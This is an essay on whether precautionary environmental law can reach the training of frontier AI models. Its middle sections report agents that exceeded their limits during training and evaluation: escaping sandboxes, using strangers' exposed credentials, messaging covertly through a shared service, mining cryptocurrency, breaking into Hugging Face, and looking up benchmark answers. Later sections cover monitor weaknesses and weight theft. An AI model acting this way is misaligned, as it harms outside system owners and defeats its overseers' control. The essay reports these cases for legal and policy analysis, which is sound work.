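# Whether training a frontier AI model is a harmful activity that precautionary law can reach

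## What training a frontier model involves and what precautionary law asks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. Its developer trains it by running a computation on thousands of specialised chips to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs. The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and health law, holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments have applied it to pollutants, fish stocks, food and genetically modified organisms, and some lawyers want to extend it to AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it already obliges states to act against the possibility that AI could end human life.

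The precautionary principle is harder to apply to training than to AI in general, because a developer can train a model and never let an outsider use it. Whether the principle covers training depends on what happens during a training run and on what a government or court must establish before it can invoke the principle.

### The life of a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model starts with random weights and works through a very large body of data, much of it text. At each step it predicts the next fragment, software measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over weeks or months, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

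During training, chips in a data centre draw electricity, cooling equipment removes the heat, and the software periodically saves a copy of the model's weights. People who live near the data centre, or near the power plants that supply it, may notice the noise, the exhaust or the strain on the grid. The model's output goes only to a scoring program at this stage, so it doesn't directly affect anyone else. But anyone who obtains a saved copy and has enough computers can run the model.

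Reinforcement learning comes later. The developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact, and adjusts the weights according to how well it does. Many of these tasks involve tools. The model writes a command, a real computer runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Developers normally confine this to a sandbox, an isolated set of machines. If the sandbox has a gap, or if the developer has deliberately allowed internet access, a command can reach a computer whose owner knows nothing about the model. Training can therefore affect not just the neighbours but, in principle, anyone with a machine online.

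During and after training, the developer or an outside tester evaluates intermediate versions of the model to find out what they can do, including whether they can break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. An evaluation does not change the model's weights. An evaluation that involves tools exposes outsiders to risk much as reinforcement learning does, and a test of hacking ability directs the model to attack a target.

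Internal use begins when the developer's staff start using a version of the model, typically for code and research. Outsiders may not know the model exists, but mistakes or misuse can still affect them. Deployment gives outside users access through a website or programming interface while the developer keeps the weights. This puts users, and anyone they use the model against, at risk, but the developer can still withdraw it. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, because anyone can copy the published file, run it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

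The stages overlap because staff may use one version while the next is still in training, and a developer may return to reinforcement learning after deployment. A law on training therefore has to define where training begins and ends. The natural boundaries are the first large pass over the data and the last adjustment before use, so a training run includes reinforcement learning with tools as well as pretraining.

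METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that the public bears risks well before a model is deployed. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes thieves who take the weights, employees who secretly misuse a model, and models that pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company. METR thought the last of these risks could arise even during training. It also argued that stopping deployment or internal use ends the risks that come from that use, whereas a developer who stops training still has weights that can be stolen. METR based its argument on how such harms could happen and cited no incident. The legal weight of that reasoning depends on how much evidence the law demands.

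### Principle 15, clause by clause

The standard wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It directs states to apply the precautionary approach widely, according to their capabilities, "in order to protect the environment". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Preston (2017), in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, traces the principle to West German clean-air legislation of the early 1970s.

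In 2006 Brian Preston, chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, decided *Telstra v Hornsby*, a case that later Australian judgments follow. Telstra, a telecommunications carrier, wanted to build a mobile phone base station in a community with poor coverage. According to the case summary from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the local council and some residents feared that the station's electromagnetic emissions would harm people's health. The court held that the precautionary principle applies only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. Telstra's station met the relevant health standards by a wide margin, so there was no such threat, and the principle did not apply. The decision does not bind courts in other countries, but it is an unusually careful reading of the Rio formula.

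Courts disagree about what counts as a *threat*, even within Australia. A South Australian court took the word to mean likelihood or probability. The Supreme Court of Victoria required only that the risk be foreseeable, meaning not "far-fetched or fanciful", and accepted that an extremely unlikely event can qualify. The choice between these tests may decide whether an AI catastrophe counts as a threat. Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on how probable such a catastrophe is, so a court that required likelihood would have little evidence to rely on.

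For *serious or irreversible damage*, Preston lists the factors that courts weigh:

- how far the damage would spread, and how large it would be for natural and human systems
- how long it would last, and how complex and interconnected its effects would be
- the value that people place on what is under threat
- whether anyone could manage the damage by acceptable means, or reverse it, and at what expense
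- how worried the public is, and whether the worry has a rational basis

A stolen or runaway model would score high on spread and on difficulty of reversal. But while the developer holds the only copy and can switch it off, the risk is more manageable, which weighs against precaution.

Read literally, *lack of full scientific certainty* would exclude nothing, because science never offers full certainty. Courts have instead looked for considerable or substantial uncertainty. They also accept weaker evidence of a threat when the possible damage is graver. The threat must still meet a minimum standard of "reasonable scientific plausibility", a phrase Preston's court took from the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer. A purely theoretical risk can meet this standard if the hypothesis is framed with methodological rigour and part of the scientific community supports it, even a minority. Speculation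 and unsupported opinion do not. METR's reasoning about training may or may not meet the standard, depending on how well researchers can support it.

Cost-effectiveness means choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, while cost-benefit analysis also involves deciding whether the protection is worth having at all. Druzin and colleagues insist that the Rio wording, *cost-effective measures*, calls only for cost-effectiveness. Australian courts reach a similar result by requiring the measure to be proportionate.

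The law firm Maddocks reports that two Australian judges have suggested a third condition, that the decision before the court must itself postpone a protective measure. This could make precautionary law much harder to apply to training. Building a phone mast requires a permit, which a court can review, but a developer does not ordinarily ask any authority for permission to start a training run, so there may be no decision for a court to review.

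### Prevention and precaution

Precaution is related to an older principle, prevention, which deals with risks that science already understands. *The Precautionary Principle*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), gives the example of motor vehicle emission standards, which regulators set based on what they know exhaust does to air. Preston distinguishes the two principles by whether the risk can be calculated. If experts can establish the causal link, work out the probability and insure against the loss, the right response is preventive and the precautionary principle does not apply. In international law, prevention also refers to a state's duty to stop foreseeable significant harm to other states from activities under its control. The standard is due diligence, so the state must take all appropriate measures but does not guarantee the result.

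In practice, no sharp line separates prevention from precaution. The European Commission acknowledged this in 2017, in a passage that the OECD quotes, reasoning that science always contains some doubt. Training produces risks along the whole range. Exhaust from a data centre's generators is a matter for prevention. Theft of weights lies in the middle, because stealing valuable files is a familiar crime but the harm a thief could do with a frontier model is much less clear. Loss of control over a model belongs at the uncertain end. Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible without knowing the likelihood, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They place human extinction through AI in the disputed class and think precaution can apply even there.

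### Weak and strong versions, and three senses of "reach"

Principle 15 is a fairly weak rule because it removes an excuse for inaction but leaves open what a state must then do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes the usual contrast with a statement that some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists produced at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under that statement, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, and its proponent bears the burden of proof. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 is stricter still, providing that "the activities should not proceed" where nobody fully understands their potential adverse effects.

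Under a reversed burden of proof, the proponent of an activity has to show safety up to some threshold, where previously the opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. Most of the argument is about where the threshold lies. Critics often take the reversal to mean that a developer must prove absolute safety, which would stop almost anything, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception. Reversing the burden also gives the proponent a reason to investigate risks, whereas a proponent whose activity counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise has a reason to avoid looking closely. This point has some force for AI, where the developer holds most of the information about a model in training.

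Support for reversing the burden of proof is uneven. The International Court of Justice declined to do it in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, and Druzin and colleagues, who favour it for AI developers, acknowledge that it lacks sufficient international backing. Even their version takes effect when a company places a product on the market, which is after training. Australian courts, however, do shift the burden once both of Preston's conditions hold, although the Rio formula they apply does not mention it.

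Because of this variety, the claim that precautionary law "reaches" training can mean three different things, and proving one may not help prove the others.

Saying that precautionary law reaches training can mean that the law permits a government to restrict it. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. This protects a government that chooses to act but does not require any government to act.

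The claim that precautionary law can reach AI training can mean that the law requires a government to restrict training. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea came close to this for mining in 2011, when it held that a state's duty of due diligence covers activities whose effects science has not yet established, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

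Or it can mean that somebody else can compel the government to act. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), private applicants persuaded the European Court of Human Rights that Romania had violated their rights by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. A duty that nobody can enforce may change very little, so this sense is often the one that matters most to people outside government.

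### Four questions for any case

The economist Alan Randall reduced the many versions of the precautionary principle to one form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces: if there is strong enough evidence that an activity poses a serious enough threat, apply a strong enough remedy. Each of these elements raises a question about training.

1. Is there an activity that the law recognises?
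2. Is the threatened damage grave enough?
3. Is the evidence more than speculation?
4. Which measure would be proportionate?

The greatest difficulty in applying precautionary law to training is that the feared harm doesn't come from a physical release. Precautionary treaties deal with substances that deplete the ozone layer, waste dumped at sea, persistent chemicals and genetically modified organisms, all of which do damage by physically entering the environment. A training run produces a file, along with heat and exhaust that environmental law already covers but that are not why people fear frontier models. The International Law Commission's rules on prevention require that the harm result from an activity's physical consequences, and lawyers still dispute whether precaution binds states as customary law at all, let alone outside environmental matters. The best available reply is METR's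 comparison with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology, which must take strong security measures long before deployment. The comparison suits stored weights well. For reinforcement learning with tools, the difficulty is smaller even without this comparison, because the model's commands can act on other people's machines during training.

A government has more options than the ban that is usually debated. It could require a developer to give notice of a large run, secure the weights, test intermediate versions at fixed points, or pause when a test goes badly. Randall wants a remedy to protect people and produce evidence about the threat, and compulsory testing during a run would do both. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a version of the principle must be consistent, so it must not recommend both for and against the same measure. A ban on training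 fails that check if it could plausibly cause a catastrophe itself, for example by leaving the most capable models to a less careful state. The objection applies much less to testing and security rules, since they allow the developer to continue training.

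## Unauthorised actions by AI agents during training, 2025 to 2026

METR argued in January 2025 that an unreleased model could harm the public, but it had no incident to cite. Developers have since reported several. The most damaging happened during evaluations, but in at least three cases an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps) acted outside its instructions during training and reached a machine or an account outside the training system.

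### ROME

ROME is an agent with about 30 billion weights, built by teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It was not a frontier model. They used much larger models, including one with 480 billion weights, to produce some of ROME's training data.

The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how its engineers discovered the problem. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The alerts were for attempts to probe the internal network and for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the engineers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the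 agent was calling tools and running code.

In one episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This kind of connection permits remote access and can weaken supervision. The agent also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The prompts did not ask for these actions, and the tasks did not require them. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning.

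The team describes consequences only for itself: wasted computing, higher bills, and legal and reputational exposure. It names no outside victim, does not identify who was at the other end of the connection, and does not say how many episodes there were. It is also slightly unclear at which stage the behaviour occurred. The account appears in a passage about preparing data and begins with the collection of trajectories, which are records of the agent's attempts at tasks, but the team later attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. Both activities fall within a training run as defined earlier, so the ambiguity matters little. The only evidence is the team's own account, though a team has little reason to invent its own security failure.

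The engineers responded by sorting the problems they had logged into three groups (safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness) and building training data around them. They also set up a red-teaming system, which tried to provoke bad behaviour by planting hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a coding job in which altering protected system files looked like a shortcut. They then prepared examples of safe conduct in such tasks for later training.

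A law that identifies dangerous training by total FLOP would probably miss a run like ROME's, because the model is modest in size. The risk to outsiders came from combining tools, a network connection and a reward for results, which a small developer can do.

### OpenAI's training run of 20 September 2026

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the fullest press account of OpenAI's incident and quotes the company's report at length. The agent's training task was to use biographical clues to find information about a person who had published a blog post. OpenAI meant it to work offline, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent identified the task as one from a published benchmark, looked for the answer in the stored data, and then began testing its network access.

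A gap in the restrictions let the agent exchange messages with a public chatbot run by another company. It sent a test question asking for the capital of France, and the chatbot answered Paris. The agent then sent 18 more questions: 14 contained clues from the task, and four asked for further ways to reach the web. The chatbot's operator suffered almost no harm.

OpenAI was also slow to stop the run. Its monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a stricter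 procedure under which responders must pause a run immediately if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Under that rule, the run should have ended about two hours sooner.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". This suggests a limit to ROME-style remedies. In reinforcement learning, a penalty makes a behaviour less likely only after the agent has tried it, so correct scoring cannot protect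 outsiders from the first attempts. Protecting them requires a separate barrier between the agent and the network.

### The pause and the safety-case guidelines

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. Accounts of the trigger differ. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure hours earlier that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites during the summer. OpenAI's report, as quoted by Business Standard, links the decision to the events of 20 September. The company's own words deserve more weight about its reasons, though both matters may have played a part.

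This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. In August it had announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger defences under which the company was resuming frontier training. OpenAI has since called the pause a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether rival laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). InfoCom adds that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, delayed pretraining by six weeks and said the reasons were unrelated to any incident.

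The pauses are relevant to proportionality because a regulator who ordered a developer to suspend a run after a failed safety test would be requiring something that a leading developer has already done twice at its own expense.

On 28 September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

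The guidelines cover reinforcement learning and leave out internal use and deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists much of what they ask of a developer:

- check the training data, by hand as well as by machine, so that training does not reward cheating
- penalise attempts to exploit the test environment
- attack the sandbox, and every service the model could touch, to find gaps before a training run does
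- keep records of the agent's actions in a form that nobody can alter
- monitor the run live, with an alert that can reach a person on call and pause the run

Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each would have a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers responsible for a run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause would have made no difference on 20 September, because a person acknowledged the alert and the run continued.

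These guidelines require OpenAI to make the case for safety before training continues, which is close to the reversed burden of proof in stronger versions of the precautionary principle. The requirement also applies earlier than the version of the principle that Druzin and colleagues propose. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, no outside body makes a decision that a court could review, and OpenAI can rewrite the guidelines at any time.

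### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents known to have happened during training look minor compared with what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI ran the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not plan to release, with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that agents left their sandbox, used login credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test tasks. An agent had already taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI, for the same reason on 9 July.

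According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face server units that process users' datasets, gained access to credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

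OpenAI says all of this happened during evaluations, not training. But the company's own chronology makes it hard to conclude from this that the worst AI incident in the sources is no evidence about training.

In May and June OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on several research models, including the prototype. It had switched off internet access and communication between agents in many of the training environments. Agents nevertheless found ways to leave one another messages through a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. On 13 May an agent in a training experiment with supervised internet access used a real person's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file it needed. The act was small, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to use the account.

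An internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the prototype more likely to use similar techniques in July.

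Training can therefore endanger outsiders in a second way, by leaving a model with habits that cause harm later, in a test or in use. This harm is harder to attribute to training in law, because the developer's decision to test the model with reduced safeguards comes between the training and the injury, and a court could treat that decision as the cause. OpenAI also says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed", and a trend observed in one run does not establish cause. Still, the claim concerns a measured change in behaviour, which is better evidence than METR had in 2025.

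### Other incidents, and their stages

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached systems outside the test environment. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

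The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an outside tester, also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a simulated hacking task. The institute had not told the agents what they were allowed to do online, which it identified as a possible cause, according to OpenAI's account of third-party evaluations.

In other cases the stage is harder to determine. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during "training or evaluation", without separating the two, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one, a model put a file of research data on the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Condon does not give the stage of the incidents on federal websites. It is also unclear what work was under way on 26 May, when agents used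 six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "unrelated research workload", which could mean either training or testing.

| Event | Stage | Harm outside the developer | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, reported December 2025 | Reinforcement learning, possibly also data collection | No victim named; a connection to an unidentified outside address | Yes, apart from the wasted computing |
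| OpenAI, 13 May 2026 | Training | An agent used a stranger's Hugging Face credential | Yes, by cancelling the credential |
| OpenAI, 26 May 2026 | Unclear ("research workload") | Agents used six strangers' credentials to create a repository | Yes, by deleting it and cancelling the credentials |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Evaluation | Break-ins at three organisations; harmful package ran on 15 systems | Unclear |
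| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Evaluation of a prototype whose training had shown similar behaviour | Break-ins at Hugging Face and one other service; copied code, data and credentials | Partly: new credentials can replace old ones, but data made public may have spread |
| UK AISI tests, 2026 | Evaluation by an outside body | Use of an exposed credential; accounts opened with outside providers | Probably |
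| US government websites, summer 2026 | Not stated | Agents gathered public information and reposted some of it | Partly, by deleting the posts |
| OpenAI's upload of research data, reported September 2026 | "Training or evaluation" | None reported; the data went online | Not with certainty |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Reinforcement learning | A test question and 18 further questions to another company's chatbot | Nothing to undo |

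The table probably undercounts incidents, because almost all of it rests on what developers chose to publish, and some disclosures are up to other firms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's agents had found weaknesses in other firms' systems and that those firms would decide whether to disclose them. The table is also a poor guide to which developer is the most careless, because the companies that publish most will look worst.

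### The case for contained faults

None of the events in the table that clearly happened during training caused anything close to serious damage. The harm consisted of a mining bill, one borrowed credential and a few questions to a chatbot. Even in July, the agents broke into only two outside services, and the intrusion at Hugging Face ended within days. These events score low on the factors that Preston lists.

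The faults also look fixable. Most of the damage occurred through an internet connection that the agents should not have had, or that they used in ways nobody intended. Training does not strictly need a live connection, and by November OpenAI had concluded, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that developers should train frontier models without one. If that isolation held, a training run would have almost no way to affect outsiders unless someone stole the weights.

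Monitoring has improved as well. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring requires a substantial but manageable amount of extra computing, which Help Net Security puts at roughly a fifth of what is used to run the monitored models.

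Some of the people most worried about the pace of AI interpret July's events similarly. The policy writer Samuel Hammond calls the recent incidents severe but blames monitoring and sandboxing that were inadequate for the models' abilities. Dean Ball, another policy writer, thinks that with "even moderate prudence" things will probably go extremely well, though he does not take that prudence for granted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, collected both views in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Most of the opinions in it date from before OpenAI explained the July attack in detail.

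### The case for a serious threat

OpenAI has repaired its isolation several times and agents have got through again, which weakens the isolation argument. It fixed the compromised internal service on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had regained access to the internet. It hardened its systems in August, and the September gap followed. In the autumn it set its strongest models to attack the rebuilt environment, and they found escapes from hardened machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. A developer that keeps finding gaps cannot be confident that it has found the last one, though it may be reassuring that tests uncovered the autumn gaps before a training run did. OpenAI itself now says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

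The replay is also somewhat weaker evidence because OpenAI built the newer system after it knew what the July attack looked like. The test shows that the system catches that attack, but it shows much less about whether the system would catch an unfamiliar one. Monitoring also depends partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Fortune cites research, including work at Anthropic, that found this reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

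An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity from an evaluation, and staff traced it to agents using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In September staff were alerted quickly but were late to stop the run. Better isolation would not have corrected either judgement.

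The larger worry is what the same faults would mean in more capable models. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including ones with published weights, to reach comparable abilities soon. In a separate post, summarised in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI warns that if AI systems took over the work of improving AI without adequate safeguards, progress could become too fast for humans to supervise, and people could lose practical control over how AI develops. The company adds that AI does not yet improve itself without human involvement.

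Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere gave a similar warning in a joint paper in late September and urged governments to find out quickly what is happening inside the laboratories, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, said the summer's incidents "should serve as a wake-up call". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the situation was now so dangerous that a laboratory should stop work on more capable models even if its rivals carried on. Mowshowitz disagreed but wrote that he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, but called the figure very approximate.

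A court applying Preston's standard would give these contributions different weight. Thomas's percentage is an opinion, and by his own account a loose one. Irving's view is an expert judgement about danger, but others in his field dispute it. The best evidence is the logs of agents exceeding their instructions in training at two unrelated developers, and the measured rise in that behaviour during a single run. None of this shows that a model could do irreversible damage, but the logs document the first steps of the feared sequence, and a substantial part of the scientific community considers the whole sequence plausible. On my reading of the standard, that is enough to make loss of control more than speculation.

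The evidence does not show that such a loss is likely, so a court could find a threat here if it requires only a foreseeable risk, but not if it requires a probable one.

The law can reach a lesser harm without a precautionary argument. Since July 2026, every frontier developer has known that an agent with tools and a faulty sandbox may break into a stranger's computers, and the events of May and September showed that training runs carry this risk. Because the harm is foreseeable, it falls under the older principle of prevention. OpenAI has already described most of the measures that prevention would call for: offline training, live monitoring, and a stopping rule that staff actually follow.

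## Stored model weights: theft, irreversibility and the control of intangible technology

Training offline would prevent most of the incidents of 2026, but the developer would still have model weights that other people want to steal. For this reason, METR called training much less reversible than deployment or internal use. A developer can end the risks of deployment or internal use by stopping them, but the weights can still be stolen after a training run stops. METR thought merely storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable threat.

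If that is right, training fits precautionary law rather well, because Principle 15 names irreversible damage and courts give it weight.

### What a developer can still undo

METR's comparison is uneven because a developer that closes its public service also keeps the weights, and a thief could still take them. Closing the service ends only the misuse that went through it. The risk of theft comes from keeping the weights, whichever activity the developer stops. Training matters to this risk because it creates the weights.

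The developer can also delete the weights if nobody has stolen a copy, though it would have to find every copy, including those the software saved during the run. Deletion would also waste an expensive investment, since training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. OpenAI decided to retire its September model and never resume training it, but retiring a model does not necessarily mean deleting its weights. Deletion also leaves behind what the developer learned, which someone could use to train a similar model. RAND, an American research institute, considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread around an organisation.

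A developer permanently loses control of a model when an outsider copies its weights. The thief can remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and the developer cannot recall it. Until then there is only a risk of irreversible loss. This weakens METR's description of training but has little effect on the legal argument, because Principle 15 applies to *threats* of irreversible damage, so a state need not wait for a theft before acting.

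Deployment, however, is less reversible than METR assumed. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, notes that training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control. Serving a model to the public involves rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and the same weights stay there through millions of requests, so a thief has more places and more time to try to steal them.

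Outsiders can also copy much of a model's capability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they send the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Their model still works if the original is switched off. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

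A government order can quickly cut off access to a deployed frontier model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic received such an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and withdrew its two newest models from every user within hours.

Using a model internally can also have lasting effects. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* points out that laboratories increasingly use their models to help build and monitor the next ones. If a model quietly sabotaged that work, the damage could remain after the laboratory stopped using that model.

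| Stage | What the developer can undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It can stop the run and delete every copy it holds | Know-how; any stolen copy; anything an agent did to outside systems |
| Internal use | It can end staff access | The weights; sabotaged code or research |
| Deployment | It can cut off all users at once | The weights; distilled imitations; information that users already have |
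| Weight release | It can stop offering the file | Every copy that others made, including those without safeguards |

As long as nobody has stolen a copy of the weights, training has fewer lasting effects than deployment. But METR is right on the narrower point that the danger of theft begins during training, so a test shortly before deployment comes too late to address it.

### How well developers guard the weights

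As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and a company that does notice may keep quiet. The same report describes uneven security, with some developers committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and disloyal staff, and others having made no public commitment.

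Specialists usually measure this security on a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, and level 3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, and level 5 could plausibly withstand their top-priority operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at roughly level 3. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were moving from level 2 to level 3. Both are personal estimates, since companies do not publish this information, but they are consistent with the international report's warning that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

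None of the known breaches involved the theft of model weights. The essay mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. It also describes an unauthorised group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day the company began a limited release. The group could use the model but did not have a copy of it, which would have given them much more.

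METR's remedy was for developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models. How demanding that is depends almost entirely on the security level required. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published only a first version of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May, and securing hardware supply chains and buildings is expected to take years, according to the international report. If a government required level 3 before the next training run, little would change at the better-secured developers, whereas requiring level 5 would probably stop frontier training for years. A security rule can therefore amount to a moratorium, and a court would then have to judge its proportionality on that basis.

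*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes an intermediate measure expressly based on the precautionary principle. Companies would by default apply stronger security to any internal model riskier than their leading public one, with protection against attackers at the fourth level as the minimum. The essay's reason is that the most dangerous models are often ones outsiders never see, such as versions without safeguards or versions researchers have deliberately made more dangerous for testing. The proposal is voluntary, but it shows that precaution can apply before release without stopping training.

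A developer could object that the thief causes the harm. The International Law Commission made a similar distinction for stockpiled weapons, since storing them does not entail using them. But domestic law often requires people who keep dangerous things to guard against theft. Such a duty hardly needs a precautionary argument, though it is uncertain how much damage a thief could do.

### What a thief would gain

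The best experiment so far is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt, with harmless materials, tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off, which is closer to a thief's situation than to an ordinary user's.

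Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (5.2% and 6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and got further through the steps of most tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

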